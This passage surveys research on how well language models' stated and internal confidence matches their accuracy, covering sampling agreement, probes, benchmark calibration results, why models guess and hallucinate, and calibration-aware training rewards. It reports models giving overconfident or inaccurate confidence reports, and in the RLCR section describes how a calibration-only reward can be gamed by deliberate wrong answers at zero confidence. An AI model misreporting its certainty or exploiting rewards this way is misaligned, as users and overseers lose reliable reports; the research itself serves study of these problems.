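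The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues prompted models to write brief reasoning, an answer and, for multiple-choice questions, a probability for each option. This works with any model that returns text, and the number can reflect the model's whole response. But the number is itself generated text, and models tend to round it as people do. The six chat models in the study gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their life-expectancy estimates, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were such multiples. Rounding creates ties, so a user who wants to check the least certain tenth of a set of answers may find half the set at 0.95.

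A worse failure is confidence that stays high and hardly changes with the answer. For one of the question sets, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that it had written them. This amounts to a verbal version of P(True). Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 95.7%, although only 52.1% were correct. GPT-o3's average confidence was 53.8%. Both models received the same prompt, so the difference comes from the models, and a user can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

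### Agreement among samples

If a model knows an answer, it should give the same one each time. For example, a model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at a temperature above 0. Six replies mean Canberra: "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice and "Canberra, in the ACT" once. Three others mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The agreement on Canberra is 0.6, but a program that only matches strings would calculate 0.3, because it would count only the three replies that are exactly "Canberra".

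Grouping replies by meaning fixes this. The software asks a smaller language model whether each of two replies implies the other and puts them in one group if so. Semantic entropy, which Mao and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, then measures how widely the replies spread over the groups. With p_g for the share of replies in group g, it is

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

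H ranges from 0, when all ten replies mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, the six different strings would give an H of 1.70, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

Agreement applies to a single answer, so Canberra gets 0.6 and Sydney 0.3, while entropy applies to the whole question and is 0.90 whichever reply the user receives. Entropy also depends on how the remaining replies are spread. If six of ten replies agree, entropy is 0.67 when the other four all give the same alternative and 1.23 when they give four different ones, although the leading answer's agreement is 0.6 in both cases. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers must convert it to one before they can check calibration, but they can compute its AUROC (how well it separates right from wrong answers) directly.

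The method needs only text, but a precise estimate takes many samples. With ten, the agreement of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, and with 100 about 0.05. The agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. If each of the three answers were a single token, halving the temperature would raise Canberra's expected share from 0.6 to 0.78 without changing the model. In practice the exact setting may matter little. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports no significant difference in results between temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

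High agreement could just mean that a question is easy for every model. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. They selected the questions that one copy answered correctly and another didn't, so question difficulty couldn't explain a difference in confidence between the copies. They used a variant of agreement that weights the most probable answers by their probabilities instead of sampling. For Marin 8B, an open model, this variant's AUROC on quiz questions was 0.886 over the full set and 0.760 over the selected questions. Some of the full-set score therefore came from differences in difficulty between questions, but 0.760 is well above chance, so agreement also follows what the particular copy knows.

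### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling more answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, as they would be for ten correct answers. The samples depend only on the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, so if Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the same ten answers would become correct but no statistic computed from them would change. Taking 1,000 samples would measure more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but would give no more information about whether those answers are correct.

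Agreement can still be calibrated over many questions. Suppose a model's answers are unanimous on 70 questions and right on 63 of them. A confidence of 0.9 for unanimous answers is then correct on average, but the seven wrong answers get the same score as the 63 right ones. A user who accepts only unanimous answers still gets one error in ten and cannot lower that rate by requiring more agreement.

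Zollo and colleagues express this limit as a mathematical bound. The gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More sampling can shrink only the gap between confidence and agreement. In their experiments, agreement over 100 samples had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. Models may repeat the same wrong answer more often when they misremember a fact than when they miscalculate, which would help explain the higher error on factual questions, although differences in grading could also contribute.

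The other methods may catch some of these errors. With P(True), the model answers a different question, so it might reject an answer that it always gives, but the same weights produce both responses, so both may contain the same mistake. Rewording the question or asking a second model helps only if the error doesn't recur. Marked answers add information from outside the model, and a classifier trained on them could learn that unanimous answers on a certain topic are often wrong.

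### Probes on internal activations

As a network processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations, often those at the last token, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers train it on questions and the model's answers, with each answer marked correct or incorrect. A trained probe adds almost no computation to a response, but it needs access to the network's activations and may work badly on questions unlike those in its training set.

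Kadavath and colleagues found this weakness with P(IK), their estimate of whether the model can answer a question. They added an output to the 52-billion-parameter model and trained it together with the rest of the network, so it was not strictly a probe. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested them on other tasks and also trained a second version on four tasks, leaving out only the mathematical word problems.

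| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC / Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Good calibration on trivia did not predict how P(IK) would perform on other tasks. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, with an excellent AUROC of 0.928, but its confidence levels were off, and training on arithmetic cut the Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidence) from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia version gave low estimates to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Broader training also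 helped with word problems, which neither version had seen, but the errors there went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

A probe can also be trained without marked answers. Zollo and colleagues sampled two responses to each training question and recorded whether they agreed. Each comparison gives only a yes or no, but averaged over many questions, the results show how agreement varies with the model's activations. The probe learns this relationship and then predicts agreement from a single response. Because it learns only from agreement, it too misses errors that the model repeats.

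### Comparing the methods on the same answers

Zollo and colleagues compared all of these sources except P(True) on nine open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems, and six answered three sets of factual questions, which makes 36 combinations of model and question set. The averages are:

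| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Probe trained on marked answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Probe trained on agreement between two samples | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |

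Agreement separated right from wrong answers much better than the other measures, as it should given that it takes a hundred times as much computation. Stated confidence did poorly even though the researchers had chosen the best of ten prompts. Letting the system skip the questions with the lowest stated confidence improved accuracy on the rest only until it had skipped about half.

The ECE comparison favors the two probes because both included a final step that fits their output to held-out data, and the first three methods did not. Applying that step to the token probabilities, using only agreement between pairs of samples, reduced ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 and left AUROC about the same, at 0.647. AUROC is therefore a better guide than ECE to how much information each source holds.

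The correction did not always work on different questions. Fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on the other, it had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probabilities. The probe trained on agreement did better, at 0.095.

Zollo and colleagues also trained a version of the probe on activations from a separate open model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, as it processed the question and the judged model's response. With five samples per training question instead of two, AUROC was 0.705 with Gemma's activations and 0.708 with the judged model's own. The method can therefore be used with commercial models that return only text. The small difference in AUROC also raises doubts about how much a probe learns from the judged model's internal state rather than from the visible question and answer.

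### How well recent models do

The study by Michael and colleagues gives the broadest comparison of stated confidence, with 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models were overconfident by nine percentage points, but this varied widely. The table gives the ECE of six of the models on each of the six question sets.

| Model | True/false trivia | Science trivia | Reading | Logic | Supplied answers | Life expectancy |
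|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

No model is best calibrated on every test, and the errors include both overconfidence and underconfidence. GPT-o3 was right on 97.7% of the reading questions but gave an average confidence of only 75.6%, so its error of 0.22 reflects underconfidence. Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate model on science trivia but had a lower ECE there than GPT-o3, because its steady confidence of about 0.95 happened to be close to its accuracy on an easy test. Llama was also highly confident on the logic puzzles, where it had the largest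 error in the table, with an average confidence of 88.8% and an accuracy of 33.7%.

For models released in 2026, the most widely reported figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects. Each model gives an answer and a confidence for each question, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how to calculate a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error from the stated confidences. This works like ECE but squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more. This table shows six models from the results dated 18 February 2026 in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is the sum of the two figures before it. It is about the confidence a model would have to state on every question to get the calibration error shown, if it overstated its confidence by the same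 amount each time.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Equivalent constant confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

When the exam appeared in early 2025, every model Scale AI had tested had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%. Higher accuracy could explain much of the drop in calibration error to around 50%. If a model always states 96% confidence, its calibration error falls from 90 to 50 points as its accuracy rises from 6% to 46%, even if it gets no better at judging its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is no better than such a model's would be. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro must have stated lower confidence on average, since a model's average confidence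 can't exceed the figure in the last column.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, two models with nearly equal accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, had calibration errors of 72% and 34%. Evidently, some developers had already found a way to get models to state lower confidence on hard questions. Accuracy has risen since then, and Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. That rise alone would lower the calibration error of a model that stayed equally confident.

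The exam's design also inflates the apparent overconfidence. Its organisers accepted an exact-answer question for review only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. If a test keeps only those 100 questions, the model's accuracy is 0 and its calibration error is 90 points. Later models were not used to select the questions, but they probably make some of the same errors. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. The calibration errors are therefore evidence about calibration on very hard questions, not in everyday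 use.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Two papers from 2025 have titles that seem to conflict but can both be true: *Reasoning models better express their confidence*, and a paper by Fu and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, whose title says that reasoning makes language models "more self-confident even when they are wrong". Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. With reasoning, it answers 80 correctly and gives every answer 0.8. It has become more confident in its wrong answers, but it was perfectly calibrated both times. If accuracy had stayed at 60%, the same rise in confidence would have been overconfidence. A finding about confidence in wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy changed.

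Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on life expectancy. The average ECE was 0.037 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Recall may explain some of the difference. The researchers searched the written reasoning for signs that models were recalling the official life tables and found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost none. On the responses with no such signs, its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, so recall probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

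It is unclear whether the length of the reasoning causes the difference, because the prompts also asked the chat models to reason briefly, and the two groups differ in age, size and training. On the logic puzzles, the groups overlapped, and calibration was more closely related to accuracy than to the group a model belonged to. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, got 96.5% right with an ECE of 0.04, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 41.9% right with an ECE of 0.39.

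A long chain of reasoning also contains another kind of confidence, in phrases such as "clearly" or "I may be wrong". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. They tested seven models on five sets of questions, from olympiad mathematics to law. A judge model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and its ratings of short texts agreed closely with people's. The faithfulness of a step is

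F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C the internal confidence. This is a different property from calibration, since a false step can get a perfect score if the model both sounds sure and is sure.

To isolate the effect of training on long reasoning, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-following models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, the median response of Llama 3.1 8B grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens with the further training. Its average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while an estimate of its internal confidence, based on activations and token probabilities, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The overall measure of faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same direction. The longer responses contained more hesitation and self-correction, but internal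 confidence did not fall, so these phrases may reflect a habit of style rather than real doubt.

This conclusion depends on what counts as internal confidence, because different measures give different results. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that got 11% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam right, average confidence was 0.82 by the estimate that combines activations and token probabilities, 0.61 by token probabilities alone, and 0.70 by agreement among ten resampled continuations of each step. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate over whole responses and 0.10 with the sampling estimate. Some of the difference in averages comes from scaling. The researchers calculate the token-based estimate by averaging logarithms, dividing by 8 and capping the result at 1, and a different divisor would give different faithfulness scores. The gap in the correlations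 is harder to explain by scaling, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the responses.

Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that had made the wording of non-reasoning models more faithful. In reasoning models, accuracy went up but faithfulness barely changed. Improving how a model reasons seems to be a separate problem from improving how it expresses uncertainty.

Changes in a model's confidence during a response may hold information that a single number loses. Mao and colleagues averaged the token probabilities within each reasoning step and looked for patterns over time that distinguish right from wrong responses. The patterns typical of wrong responses were similar across different kinds of task, while those of right responses varied more. This is encouraging for detecting failures, but it doesn't show that a longer chain of reasoning makes the final confidence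 more accurate. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked on long programming tasks. To find out whether longer reasoning helps, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with different limits on its reasoning and measure accuracy and confidence at each limit.

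## Training models to state their confidence

Many tests give a language model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is never worse. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, because pretraining makes errors likely and most tests then reward guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

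### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that every statement in the pretraining text is true, and show that a network trained to imitate it will still write false ones. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The judge's test is an even mixture of real training statements and random false ones. The rate at which the model writes false statements then satisfies

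error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, compares two probabilities for the group of statements that the judge accepts: the one the model gives to the whole group and the group's actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of the whole group up or down would reduce the training loss. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore also write false ones.

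Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate that the minimum error rate on such facts is close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

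The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it does not imitate the text. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it is a much weaker measure than ECE because it checks the probabilities of text at a single threshold.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are tested. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower than an answer that contains hallucinations. If developers choose their models and training methods by these scores, they will favour models that guess.

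OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, illustrates this with results from two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last row can be derived from the others.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Correct among attempted questions | 46% | 24% |

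o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the GPT-5 model's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. If the GPT-5 model had skipped questions at random, it would have got about 46% right by answering all of them, nearly twice o4-mini's accuracy. More likely, it tended to skip questions it would have got wrong, which would suggest some self-knowledge.

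Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests should state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper incorrectly gives 2) and 9 points at 0.9. With a penalty of 1 point, the two models in the table would have scored −4 and −51 per hundred questions, so both would have scored higher by answering nothing. However, neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty, so they might have behaved differently on such a test.

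### Objections to the argument

The weakest step in the argument is the link between tests and training. Guessing is mathematically the best strategy on most tests, but that doesn't prove it is why developers' models guess. Models released under much the same scoring conventions have behaved very differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The later o4-mini almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the time. Scoring conventions may well encourage guessing, but developers can evidently train models to guess less.

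In an article for The Conversation, Wei Xing doubts that better scoring would be enough. He argues that hallucinations will persist until business incentives change, because users want confident answers and computing costs favour fast, overconfident responses. He agrees that tests reward guessing, so he objects more to the remedy than to the explanation.

Another problem is what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a fact as whatever the training distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it made a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones. But real training text contains many errors, and a model that repeats a popular misconception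 is imitating its data correctly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the training text are a separate cause of model errors, which would push the error rate above their minimum.

Finally, the argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it claims to be sure. On a right-or-wrong test, a model could guess a birthday and give the guess a confidence of 0.003 without losing points. The stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so training for accuracy gives the model no incentive to keep it accurate.

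### A reward for accurate confidence

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the squared error averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), by the algebra that makes the Brier score proper. The expected reward is therefore

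p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. The average score is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average at a stated confidence of 0.8 and 0.60 at a confidence of 1. An answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average at a confidence of 0.3 and −0.40 at a confidence of 1.

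The formula has to keep the reward for correctness. Without it, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns −0.16 on average even with the right confidence, while a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum, 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could be exploited this way. The logarithmic score has the same weakness even alongside the correctness reward, because its penalties have no upper limit. A deliberate error at a confidence of 0 still earns 0, more than the average for any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the weight of the squared error would also favor deliberate errors over some honest answers. The best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right would then be 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5.

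RLCR trains an unsure model to guess with low confidence rather than abstain, so users can decide which answers to ignore. Stating a confidence of 0 gives a reward of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it works like saying "I don't know". If the model instead states its true probability of being right, p, its expected reward is p², which is slightly better than 0 even for an unlikely guess. A drawback is that RLCR gives little reward for improving accuracy on hard questions. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the expected reward when only correctness counts, but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

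### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with a set of paragraphs, and answering it takes facts from two of them. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The researchers rewarded a comparison model only for correctness. The table also gives averages over six other sets of questions not used in training.

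| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
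| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have output confidence near 100% for every answer. Its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC of 0.50 means its stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than before training, but only because its accuracy rose. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

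RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement in discrimination was less impressive, since the comparison model's answer-token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence. The model learned more about how often it is right on questions like these than about which of its answers are wrong. Some of what it learned may be about the difficulty of the questions rather than its own ability, because a missing paragraph makes a question harder for anyone, and a model could lower its confidence whenever it detects one. On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is the lowest in the table but still large.

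The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without an analysis. The RLCR model's responses without the analysis averaged 113 tokens, compared with 92 for the comparison model. Xing's point about computation is therefore weak when the model only states a number.

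In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% instead of 72.9%). Damani and colleagues also tried a version first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. It was better calibrated on mathematics and other subjects, but its accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model scored before any of this training.

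### Revisions in 2026

Later researchers found that RLCR can sacrifice more accuracy than these results suggest. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. When they trained the model only for correctness, its accuracy improved, but its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and it became more overconfident. Adding a calibration reward reduced both the overconfidence and the accuracy gain.

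They explain this as a conflict between two adjustments to the same weights. Suppose correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the correct responses more probable, which raises the average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, training for calibration lowers the average by making high-confidence responses less probable, and many of those are correct. The two adjustments then partly cancel. The proof derives the calibration adjustment with the model's accuracy held fixed, so it doesn't account for better accuracy also reducing overconfidence. The proof also doesn't contradict the derivation behind RLCR. An accurate and calibrated model still gets the highest reward, but training may have trouble reaching it.

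Ma and colleagues propose separating the rewards. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration adjusts only those of the confidence tokens. Across five mathematics tests, this method was as accurate as training for correctness alone and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

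*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also revises the training target. It has the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers, and trains each to predict something different. Training already samples several responses to each question. If six of eight are correct, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight responses, while the target for the second is 1 in the six correct responses and 0 in the two wrong ones. The first confidence is therefore an estimate of the model's ability to solve the question, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), and the second is an estimate of whether this particular answer is correct, like their P(True).

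Mixing up the two targets does more damage to the confidence stated after an answer than to the confidence stated before reasoning. If the confidence before reasoning had targets of 1 and 0, the best number would still be 0.75, since the model can't yet know which response it will write, and training would only be noisier. But a target of 0.75 for every finished answer would train the model to ignore any mistake it could see in its own work. Ma and colleagues blend the two targets, which causes a milder version of this problem. With equal weights, a wrong answer in the example has a target of 0.375 even if the error is obvious.

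On a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER gave a 7-billion-parameter model an expected calibration error 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method did. The model's accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on questions unlike the training data, where it consistently reduced calibration error.

A third problem is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most took one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

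The researchers prove that training pushes a model toward a given number in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question and states either 0.95 or 0.3. Stating 0.3 earns a higher reward, but if the model does so only once in a hundred responses, the push toward 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if it stated the two numbers equally often.

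When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its answers among a few common confidence values until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A falling ECE is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to recognise its errors. Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. They started from a model that had only been pretrained, which may have been less fixed in how it stated confidence, but their questions were also different.

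Wang, Luo and colleagues first train the model on examples to broaden the range of confidence levels it states before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question, replace each stated confidence with a blend of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness, and select equal numbers of examples for each confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Over 16 tests, this training improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

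### Accuracy or consistency

Training can improve a model's stated confidence without showing what the model bases it on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so a right answer depended mostly on whether the model knew it. The researchers held back whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

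They computed two quantities for each question from the probabilities that the model gave to the M options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

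The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They added a small set of adjustable weights to the network and a probe that turned its final activations into a number between 0 and 1. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy on the held-back topics (0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that part of this increase could come from the switch from words to a probe.

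In medicine, the trained estimates followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were accurate when the model reliably picked the right option and far too high when it reliably picked a wrong one. They never fell below 0.25, the chance of guessing right among four options, although the model's accuracy was often much lower. In arithmetic, the estimates followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency. Averaged across all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency in science and medicine, and 0.27 higher in arithmetic.

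Yax and colleagues suspected that the cause was how similar the test questions were to the training questions, rather than arithmetic itself. The held-back arithmetic category was easy multiplication, and the training set included easy addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology had no training categories that similar to it. They therefore tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on the other sets. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on all the sets, including arithmetic, so the subject alone does not explain the difference.

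The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The farther away a question was, the closer the estimate came to consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The estimates also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, the estimates still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. Information about how consistent the answers will be is therefore present in the network well before it computes the output probabilities.

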